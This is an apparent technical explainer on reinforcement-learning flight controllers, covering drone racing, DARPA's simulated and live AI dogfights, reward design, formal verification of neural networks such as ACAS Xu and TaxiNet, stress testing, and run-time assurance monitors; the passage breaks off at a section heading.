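*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a racing drone called Swift. Its policy network takes in 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and attitude, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for the previous command. It outputs the total thrust and three rotation rates. The network has two layers of 128 nodes and about 21,000 parameters. The team trained it on 100 simulated drones at once for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The critic is used only in training, and the drone flies with the policy network alone.

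### A reward for holding height

Suppose a drone has to hover at a height h_ref, and the designer writes

r = −(h − h_ref)²

The best possible score is zero. Suppose the throttle can accelerate the drone up or down at 5 metres per second squared, and the policy switches between these limits 50 times a second. Each push lasts 0.02 seconds, so the drone stays within a quarter of a millimetre of its target height. A policy that flies smoothly but hovers 10 centimetres too low loses 0.01 points a step, more than 100,000 times as much as the switching policy.

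So the controller earns more reward by swinging the throttle abruptly back and forth. On a real drone, this would overheat the motors and shake the sensors. With a lag of 25 milliseconds, which is realistic for a small racing drone, the motors would also reach less than 40 percent of each commanded swing.

The usual remedy is to charge for changes in the command u:

r = −(h − h_ref)² − λ (u_t − u_{t−1})²

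The switching policy changes u by 10 at every step and now loses 100λ, so the smooth policy scores higher if λ is above 0.0001. If λ is far too large, the drone responds to gusts too slowly.

Under this reward, a drone can also score higher by crashing than by staying in the air. Suppose gusts keep the average squared error at 1, so the drone loses 1,500 points over a 30-second run. If hitting the ground simply ends the run, a drone hovering at 5 metres can dive at full throttle and lose only about 350. To remove that advantage, the designer would have to deduct at least 1,150 points for a crash, ignoring γ.

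Swift's reward function gives points for each metre of progress towards the next gate and for keeping the camera pointed at it, and deducts points for abrupt commands and crashes.

### Moving to a real aircraft

A policy trained in a simulator can fail in the air because the real aircraft responds differently from the simulated one or because its state estimate is noisier. Engineers can measure these differences and add them to the simulator. The Swift team flew an early policy for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded the drone's true motion. They modelled the errors in its state estimate and in the simulated forces, then trained the policy for another 20 million steps with those errors included.

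The alternative is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated aircraft's properties widely enough that the real aircraft should fall within the range. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) varied the drag, motor strength and other properties of their simulated racing drone, mostly by 40 to 50 percent. The policy then has to work with both weak and strong motors, so it is harder for it to fly any one drone at its limit. They trained their fastest network with narrower ranges for several properties.

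### The simulated dogfights of 2020

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in close combat. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, built the winning agent, which then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The programme manager, Col. Daniel Javorsek, said the AI had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment", according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

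The biggest limit of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials was that the AI agent had perfect information about both aircraft, as Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reported. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second and also beat a trained F-16 instructor 5–0. The simulator gave this agent the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and rotation rates without sensor noise, whereas a real aircraft would have to estimate them from radar, cameras or a data link. The contest therefore tested how well agents chose manoeuvres and how precisely they flew, but not whether they could first assess the situation from sensor data.

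An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was within 3,000 feet and inside a narrow cone ahead of the aircraft's nose, so the agents did not fire a gun. The human flew in a virtual-reality headset and did not feel the g-forces. The Next Web (2020) reported that Javorsek warned the winner might have been relying on "some weird digital artifact" of the simulation.

### The X-62A flights

AI agents first flew a real fighter in December 2022. The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Agents from four developers flew it against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but doesn't describe them.

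DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme made 21 test flights up to September 2023, ending with dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

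This is good evidence that a learned policy can control a full-size fighter in violent manoeuvres. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has published who won, so how well the policy fought is unknown. The number of dogfights isn't public either, and the statement about safety pilots covers only the dogfights.

The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of almost 5,000 per flight. Engineers often updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. A separate safety system made this possible. Because the software kept changing, the flights tested a series of controllers. Even if one unchanged controller had flown all 21 without an intervention, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its intervention rate would be 13 percent per flight.

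*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. The live flights therefore replaced the simulated aircraft of 2020 with a real one, but apparently kept another simplification, easy access to information about the opponent.

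### Racing against human champions

Drone racing provides much better public data, because race times and crashes are published. Human racers fly small quadcopters through a series of gates, using video from an onboard camera.

The drone Swift raced three champions on an indoor track where they had practised for a week. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. If it were only evenly matched with the champions, it would still win at least 15 races about one time in five, so it had reached champion level without clearly surpassing it. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, but its camera delivered only a quarter as many frames per second as theirs.

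Swift's training relied on external cameras to measure its true motion. The organisers of an April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi banned such aids and limited each autonomous drone to one forward camera and a set of motion sensors. MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, beat three world champions in a knockout tournament. Its network commanded the motors directly, 500 times a second.

None of the three humans recorded a finishing time against MonoRace, and MonoRace didn't record one in the final either, so its victory depended partly on who crashed. But it was also much faster, finishing its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the best human time in any heat was 19.14 seconds.

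A human pilot, MinChan Kim, won the next contest in January 2026, beating a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four. According to the organiser, A2RL, the drone hit a gate in the last heat and could not recover. It had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds. The three contests suggest that learned controllers are now at least as fast as human champions on a known track, but still crash too often to win reliably.

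### VENOM and the paired combat drones

The X-62A is one of a kind, but in July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the VENOM programme, which adapts standard fighters without changing their core software. The method therefore no longer needs a special research aircraft. DARPA did not say how many flights had taken place, which manoeuvres the agent flew, or how often the pilot took over. The aircraft will next test several agents in combat beyond visual range, where the opponent appears as a radar contact that may be wrong or missing. By September, AI systems were "routinely" flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

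On 26 October, two uncrewed FQ-44A jets, built by Anduril, flew coordinated combat manoeuvres over a Nevada test range, according to *FQ-44A Fury* (Karaiosifidis, 2026). Shield AI's Hivemind software controlled the manoeuvres. According to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026), this was the first time aircraft of this class had flown in formation and carried out air-combat tactics beyond visual range under Hivemind.

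Unlike the earlier tests, the flight demonstrated coordination between two aircraft. No success rate appears to be public. "AI" could refer to behaviour that Hivemind learned or behaviour that engineers wrote, and there appears to be no public account of which parts are which. A learned tactic also depends on the autopilot that carries it out, and the autopilot was the part that failed on the YFQ-42A.

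### When the simulator is wrong

Kaufmann and colleagues tested how a controller performs in conditions its simulator left out. They compared Swift with a policy trained in an idealised simulator, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All four finished the course in the idealised simulator. When the team added realistic aerodynamics or realistic errors in the state estimate, Swift still finished every time, but none of the other three completed a lap.

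Swift had an advantage because its training included data from the real drone. The alternatives got further round the track when the researchers gave them the same data on estimation errors, but only Swift finished reliably. The conventional controller's failure shows that a bad model can cause problems for conventional controllers as well as learned ones.

MonoRace later succeeded with domain randomisation on a real track, so the method can work if the randomised ranges are wide enough and suit the aircraft. During its fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the simulator's by more than 30 percent, but the drone stayed under control.

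The simulator predicted real lap times closely but was a poor guide to safety. It predicted a success rate of about 90 percent for every network. In real flights, the network that won the time trial finished five of seven, while the most reliable one finished 38 of 43. Errors in the drone's vision, which the simulator left out, caused some of the real crashes.

Very small mismatches can matter too. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks with identical inputs on two types of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about one part in a million, probably because of rounding. Over a long dogfight, this difference sometimes turned a win into a loss. If such a difference doubled every second, it would grow a millionfold in 20 seconds. To address this, the team cut the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two. A network therefore needs to be tested again on any flight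 computer that differs from the training computer.

### Situations missing from training

Swift's network had no input for the other drone, so it could not learn to avoid it, and Swift lost four of its 25 races in collisions. MonoRace also had no input for other drones. In a race between four autonomous drones, it flew into another team's drone while lapping it and finished third.

Swift's training also ended each run at a crash, so the policy never practised recovering from one, whereas human racers often hit something and carry on. The same weakness decided the January 2026 final. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, also blamed unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from nearby drones for some losses of control (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). The team had trained with disturbances, but she said that "sometimes, when you're racing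 for real, you only discover the problems after the flight".

A simulator may include a dangerous situation but produce it too rarely for a controller to learn to handle it. In the early dogfight trials, Heron's agents flew below the minimum altitude in almost half of the fights in which they were on the defensive. Heron made fixing this its main goal before the final. In the fifth fight, the human pilot tried to exploit the weakness by drawing the agent down towards the minimum altitude, but failed.

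The discount factor γ can make such mistakes harder to train away. Lockheed Martin's agent used a γ of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, so a penalty ten seconds ahead counted for less than 1 percent of its full value. The team dealt with rare situations by starting many runs in them. For two of its policies, each fight began with one aircraft in the other's sights, and both aircraft could take ten times the normal damage, which gave the policies longer to learn.

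### High scores for unwanted flying

The dogfight simulator's damage rule shows how a score can encourage behaviour that nobody would accept in training flights. With the opponent in the cone at a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

D = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

for distances between 500 and 3,000 feet. An attack from 1,000 feet did four times as much damage as one from 2,500 feet. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take nearly head-on gunshots, but the simulator had no penalty for either. Javorsek said both aircraft were violating these limits "routinely". The human pilot thought that habits formed under the rules had been a disadvantage.

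Head-on attacks may be good tactics in a real war, so it is debatable whether the agents exploited a flaw or found a better way to fight. But they had learned to accept a collision risk that their designers hadn't penalised. Lockheed Martin's team penalised one policy for getting too close to its opponent but left that penalty out for the two policies it trained to shoot, and both of those learned to attack from the front.

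Designers can penalise only the unwanted behaviour they have thought of, so it also helps to watch the policy fly. Lockheed Martin's team had a former pilot review recorded fights, then revised the rewards.

### Jerky and violent commands

Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, credited much of the 2020 win to smoothness. Heron's agent changed its commands about 10 times a second, while many competitors seemed to change theirs 50 times a second. When two agents faced each other, Heron's could keep its opponent in the cone while the other's aim wavered. Bell's explanation did not come from a controlled experiment, and the agents differed in many other ways.

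MonoRace's network could take a motor from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds and produce 7 g of thrust. Together with vibration, these violent commands pushed the accelerometers past their 16 g limit, making their readings badly wrong. The Kalman filter could then no longer track the drone's position. The drone crashed on two of four flights that relied on the accelerometers throughout.

The team added a check that compared the measured acceleration with a prediction based on the motor speeds and the drone's motion. When the two differed by more than 22 metres per second squared, the filter used the prediction instead. The next three flights succeeded, but a drone that crashed on half its flights would still have a one in eight chance of completing three in a row.

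Hard acceleration also bent the camera cable towards noisy electronics. Over ten flights, this corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images, and two of the flights ended in crashes. Penalizing changes in the command reduces this kind of stress but doesn't fully solve the problem. The two fastest MonoRace networks had such a penalty, but the most reliable one did not.

### Deliberately misleading inputs

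MonoRace completed the course with half of its images corrupted, but it could still be vulnerable to an attacker, because accidental errors tend to cancel out and an attacker can choose errors that don't. Suppose a network adds up n inputs with equal weights. If each input has a random error of size ε, the total error is typically about ε√n. If an attacker chooses the direction of every error, the total is εn, which is √n times larger. MonoRace's gate detector works on images of 384 by 384 pixels. Counting one input per pixel, √n is 384, so an attacker could have a large effect with changes too small for a person to see. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, so this is only a rough guide.

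An attacker could also change the scene instead of the pixels, for example by placing a decoy gate slightly to one side of the real one. MonoRace rejects detected gate corners that don't fit together or that lie more than 100 pixels from their predicted positions. These checks usually catch random corruption, but the decoy might pass because its corners would fit together.

An attacker who knows how a drone reacts to what it detects can use that reaction against it, even when the detection is correct. *Countering a Drone in a 3D Space* cites research in which a trained agent pushed another drone off course by exploiting its automatic collision avoidance.

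Public flight results don't include a measured failure rate for attacks like these. The racing drones met only accidental interference, and the X-62A's opponents were cooperating in a test. An enemy pilot would have good reason to look for manoeuvres that the policy handles badly. If one worked, it could be repeated against every aircraft running the same frozen network.

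## Proving properties of neural network controllers

A learned controller can pass millions of tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. But a frozen network is a fixed mathematical function f, so engineers can try to prove something about every input in a region X:

if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y

The statement to be proved is that every input in a set X gives an output in Y, the set of acceptable outputs. For example, X might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and Y every output that commands a turn. A solver program either proves the statement, finds a counterexample (an input in X with an unacceptable output), or runs out of time.

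### A network with two nodes

Many networks consist of nodes that compute relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two of them:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2, and the solver has to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the property. y can't actually reach 2, because x would have to be 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second.

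The solver can find the exact range by splitting the problem at x = 1, where the second node switches on. Below 1, the second term is 0, so y = x. Above 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 1, and the property holds.

This precision takes computing time, because each node that could be either on or off can double the number of cases. With 300 such nodes, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The solver could instead cut the inputs into thin slices and use interval arithmetic on each, but that gets slow too. In the example, a slice of width w above x = 1 gives bounds of 1 − w and 1 + w, so getting within 0.01 takes 100 slices. With five inputs, 100 slices of each would make 10 billion boxes. Practical solvers start with bounds that are quick to compute and split only where those bounds are too wide.

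### The 45 networks of ACAS Xu

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones, which advises the aircraft to turn. Its lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for a certified flight computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

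Each network has 300 relu nodes and five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed.

Two more quantities determine which network runs: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are at the same height, which the designers rounded to one of nine values. That makes 5 × 9 = 45 networks. Each network scores "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

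Engineers can inspect every entry in a table, but a network also produces outputs for inputs that fall between the entries. Developers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a bad output for one of those inputs.

### What Reluplex proved and disproved

The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the property being checked. It lets a node's output temporarily not match its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a node into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Often only about a tenth of the nodes needed to be split.

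The researchers checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for all 42 networks checked |
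| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network checked |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network checked |

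The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the property was wrong in those cases. The failure in the last row was a real error, because the network's output didn't match the table it was supposed to imitate. The developers planned to retrain that network.

Retraining can introduce new errors elsewhere. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an alternative for ACAS Xu, in which the controller first checks a small table of stored regions and runs the network only if the input lies outside them. If the stored regions cover every input on which the network is wrong, the controller gives the right answers and still uses much less memory than the full table.

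Reluplex can also prove that small errors in the inputs won't change the advisory, which is a defence against misleading inputs an attacker might choose. But these proofs covered only inputs close to five chosen points. Proving this for all inputs at once worked only on small networks.

### Solvers in 2026

Reluplex proved the first property for 41 networks in an average of 2.7 hours of computing each. In this year's solver competition, PyRAT proved it for all 45 in one to three seconds each. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

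Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of the 13 solvers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The problems include the property on which Reluplex timed out.

Solvers can now handle some much larger networks. The winning solver, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But it settled only 38 of 60 problems about far smaller image classifiers, many of which were problems chosen because they were hard.

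Solvers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one such answer out of more than 3,000, but NeuralSAT, another established solver, gave 94. The organisers eventually want to require each solver to output a proof that a separate program can check.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish a property that fails on one input in ten from one that fails on one in a billion. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a property. These bounds depend on how likely each input is, which engineers have to estimate from real encounters.

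### From outputs to collisions

Closed-loop verification covers the controller and the aircraft together over time, because a proof that the network commands a turn doesn't show that the turn avoids a collision. The turn may come too late, or the network may reverse it a few seconds later.

The usual method is reachability analysis. It starts with the set of all possible initial states, calculates every state the aircraft could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe. The calculated sets may include states the aircraft can't reach, but they never omit any that it can.

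Suppose an aircraft starts within 10 metres of its glide slope. Each second its controller removes half the height error e, and a gust adds up to 1 metre in either direction:

e′ = e − 0.5e + d

The largest possible error falls from 10 metres to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2. If the safety limit is 12 metres, the aircraft never reaches it. But if the solver bounds the correction separately from the error, as interval arithmetic would, it gets 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 metres after one second and can't prove that the aircraft stays within the limit. As with the two-node network, the solver has to track how the correction depends on the error.

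Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every state in which the two aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They repeatedly calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, until they ran out of possible earlier states or reached a starting state in which the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart.

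Rounding the positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks made verification manageable, because the rounded controller has a finite number of inputs and the networks could be run on each one. The set of near-collisions was divided into about 1.27 million pieces, which were checked separately.

They usually found a path to a near-collision within a minute. When they replayed such cases on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still came within 500 feet. In one case a fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the drone was already moving out of its path when the networks turned it back. In another, the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder's direction had passed directly behind the drone, so the input for that direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees.

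These failures occurred under conditions easier than real flight, with perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. But the networks imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the failures don't show that the current version is unsafe.

Bak and Tran proved that the rounded controller is safe if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (592 to 711 knots) and the other assumptions hold. Almost no drone flies that fast. They found another near-collision when the original networks were in control and the drone flew at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

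Random simulation would have been unlikely to find that case. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, Bak and Tran found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters. In 150 million such encounters, the drone's speed in a near-collision was never above 343 feet per second. Simulation is still useful for estimating how often a system fails overall. But a collision-avoidance system can reduce the total number of collisions and still cause new ones, as the turn back into the intruder's path shows.

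### TaxiNet: when the input is a picture

TaxiNet is a network that helps to steer an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the right wing. Researchers have studied it on a simulated Cessna Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. A handwritten formula then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

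with p in metres and the angles in degrees. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs with obvious physical ranges. TaxiNet's image, even after heavy reduction, has 8 × 16 = 128 pixels, so splitting each pixel's range just once would create 2¹²⁸ cases. The input set X is also hard to specify, because most combinations of pixel values look like noise and nobody can write down a formula for the ones that look like a runway.

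Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a second network. (Sydney Katz led this work, and Guy Katz led Reluplex.) The team trained the second network on 10,000 images from a flight simulator to draw the runway from any given p and θ. Two extra inputs accounted for other variations, such as the aircraft's position relative to the painted dashes. Connecting this generator to TaxiNet produced a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

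They then divided the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells, calculated the range of steering angles for each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If it starts with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

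The proof covers only images the generator can produce. The training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for later work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because the generator produced flawed images near the extremes. To check how realistic the generator was, they measured the distance from each training image to the closest image it could produce. This check can reveal a bad generator, but it doesn't cover scenes missing from the training images.

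Noise is one such gap. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel in a simulation that started 5 metres off the centreline. The aircraft was required to have at least a 90 percent chance of being within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres of taxiing, and it fell short. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the generator doesn't produce noisy images. *SAVER* needed only 381 simulated runs to estimate the probability to within 10 percentage points with 99.9 percent confidence, but its estimate applies to one starting position, whereas the proof covers a range of them.

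Later work has tried to make the image model more realistic. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) points out that the 2021 proof depended on shrinking 200 × 360 pixel colour images to 8 × 16 greyscale and replacing the original generator with a simpler one. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies a newer type of image model to the same taxiing problem.

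In this year's competition, nine solvers settled all 60 problems based on the combined generator and controller, so solvers are no longer the main obstacle for the small version. Making the generator realistic is harder, because no solver can check whether it can produce every image a real camera might capture.

### Bounding the errors and monitoring the network

Engineers can avoid modelling images altogether by measuring how wrong the network's estimates are and proving that the aircraft can tolerate errors of that size. Suppose TaxiNet's heading estimate is always too high by b degrees. The aircraft settles where the steering angle is zero, so its distance from the centreline is

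0.44b / 0.74 ≈ 0.6b metres

A constant error of 2.5 degrees would therefore use up Boeing's entire 1.5-metre allowance, even if the estimate of p were perfect.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this idea to errors that can change from moment to moment. It sets bounds that cover a chosen share of the observed errors, then calculates every starting state from which errors within those bounds could drive the aircraft into an unsafe state. In one example, a controller that reacted too strongly to heading error let the aircraft drift off course while the estimates showed it as aligned.

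One of the bounds covered 99.7 percent of observed errors. At ten images a second, an estimate would fall outside it about once every 33 seconds. A single bad estimate would do little harm because it affects the steering for only a tenth of a second. But a shadow or a faded centreline could produce many bad estimates in a row, which the calculation would not cover.

A monitor can check for such cases while the aircraft is moving. Cofer and colleagues described a run-time assurance system for learned taxiing in 2020, and researchers have since tried other designs on similar simulated problems. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) divides the aircraft's position and heading into 15 possible states. It uses conformal prediction, which calculates from a separate set of labelled images how many states the network must list to include the true one with a chosen probability.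 The shield then looks for an action that is safe for the listed states. For example, if the list includes both "left of centre" and "on the centreline", the shield should block a sharp left turn.

*GUARDIAN* (2026) protects a simulated aircraft against an attacker who alters its camera images. Without this protection, small changes to the images could steer the aircraft out of its safe region. GUARDIAN uses a neural network solver to bound the effect of such changes, and reachability analysis to decide when to alter the steering command.

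The conformal monitor's guarantee holds only if the images in service resemble the ones used to set it up, and new weather could make them differ. GUARDIAN's bounds hold only if the attacker's changes stay within an assumed limit, which a painted false centreline could exceed.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

When a system is too complicated for a proof, engineers can search for failures directly. A failure that needs an absurd coincidence matters less than one that needs only an unlucky minute. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances d₁, d₂, … that makes the system fail:

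maximise log p(d₁) + log p(d₂) + … over all sequences that end in failure

The search program often uses reinforcement learning. It controls the disturbances instead of the aircraft, and it gets a higher score when the disturbances that cause a failure are more probable.

Suppose gusts push a taxiing aircraft sideways by a random amount each second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the aircraft leaves the runway if the pushes add up to 10 metres to the left in ten seconds. This example ignores steering. Leaving out a constant, the log probability of a sequence is −½ Σ (d/0.5)², where d is the size of each push in metres. A single push of 10 metres scores −200, while ten pushes of 1 metre score −20 and are far more likely. Random simulation would produce a failure only about once in 8 billion runs, but a search can learn to produce one by pushing the same way every second.

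*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used this method on ACAS X prototypes supplied by the FAA. It searched for the most likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft, and for cases where ACAS X and TCAS performed differently. The development team received the results while it could still change the design. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer applied the method to aircraft taxiing. It found failures that required more probable image disturbances than the failures found by other search methods.

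The method also works on conventional software, because it only requires running the system and observing the result. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, used it to find inconsistencies in the routes that a flight computer predicted. The method found more failures than the baseline methods, and more likely ones. But an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are no failures, and the ranking is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities. If real gusts tend to come from one side, the ten-push sequence is much more likely than the formula gives.

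### Does a proof make the aircraft safe?

A proof covers only the specified property and the assumed model. Reluplex proved that in certain cases the ACAS Xu networks always turn for an intruder directly ahead, yet the same set of networks could still cause a near-collision. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) points out that TaxiNet estimates only the aircraft's offset from the centreline, not its position on the airport. An aircraft could therefore satisfy every property proved for TaxiNet while taxiing along the wrong runway. Conventional software has the same problem, since the Watchkeeper that registered a landing at 325 feet was following its specification.

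Supporters can reply that testing also depends on assumptions, which are often buried in a simulator. A proof requires engineers to state their assumptions, so they can check them one at a time. For instance, they can measure how often real intruders turn and repeat the analysis with turning intruders. Within its stated limits, a proof also rules out the rare failures that random tests miss.

The reply is convincing for ACAS Xu, where the inputs are physical quantities and the motion of the aircraft is well understood. It is weaker for TaxiNet, because nobody can list everything that might appear in a camera image. The objection applies less to counterexamples than to proofs. A near-collision in a simplified model with perfect sensors and a straight-flying intruder still reveals a real design fault, because the finished system has to handle that case. A proof of safety in the same model does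 not cover an intruder that turns.

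## Monitoring a controller in flight and overriding it

Run-time assurance is an alternative to proving that a controller is safe. A controller that engineers can't fully verify flies the aircraft, while a simpler system monitors it and takes over before the aircraft crosses a safety limit.

### From Simplex to an industry standard

The essential parts of the arrangement are an untrusted controller, a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. The backup does little more than keep the aircraft safe, for example by levelling the wings and pulling up, so engineers can verify it much more thoroughly than a neural network.

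Seto, Sha and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 1998 as the Simplex architecture, a way to upgrade control software safely while a system is running. In 2001 Lui Sha applied it to aerospace and summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces how the idea became an industry standard. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) were using the name "run-time assurance" by 2013, and the standards body ASTM published the first edition of F3269 in 2017. NASA and the FAA commissioned a study comparing run-time assurance with conventional software assurance. The resulting paper, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), uses an imaginary electric aircraft that switches from highly automated software to simpler software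 when it nears a safety limit.

The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), adds a fifth part, which checks the incoming data:

| Part | ASTM's name | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Complex Function | Normally flies the aircraft |
| Input checks | Input Manager | Reject impossible readings and compare related ones |
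| Monitor | Safety Monitor | Detects that the aircraft is heading for a limit |
| Backup controller | Recovery Function | Keeps the aircraft within its limits |
| Switch | RTA Switch | Passes on exactly one controller's command |

The ASTM standard distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. The gap between them must leave room for the whole recovery. If the aircraft crosses the limit, ASTM counts that as a failure of the run-time assurance system, even if the untrusted controller caused the danger.

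### How late can the backup act?

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and the backup can pull up at 4 g. In a pull-up, about 1 g of that supports the aircraft's weight and the other 3 g curve its path. The path is roughly part of a circle with radius

R = V² / (g(n − 1)) = 200² / (9.81 × 3) ≈ 1,360 metres

where n is the load factor, the lift divided by the weight. The height lost before the aircraft is level is

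R (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 180 metres

If the monitor, switch and control surfaces take one second to respond, the aircraft loses another 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres. The monitor must therefore act at least 280 metres above the ground, plus a margin. If the aircraft has to roll for a second to level its wings before pulling up, it loses roughly another 100 metres.

At 200 metres the aircraft hasn't hit anything, but this backup can no longer save it. The safe set contains the states from which the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits, and it is smaller than the set of all states within those limits. The safe set also depends on the backup. At 250 metres, an aircraft pulling up at 4 g would hit the ground, but one pulling up at 5 g would need only about 240 metres and would just clear it.

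### Automatic ground collision avoidance

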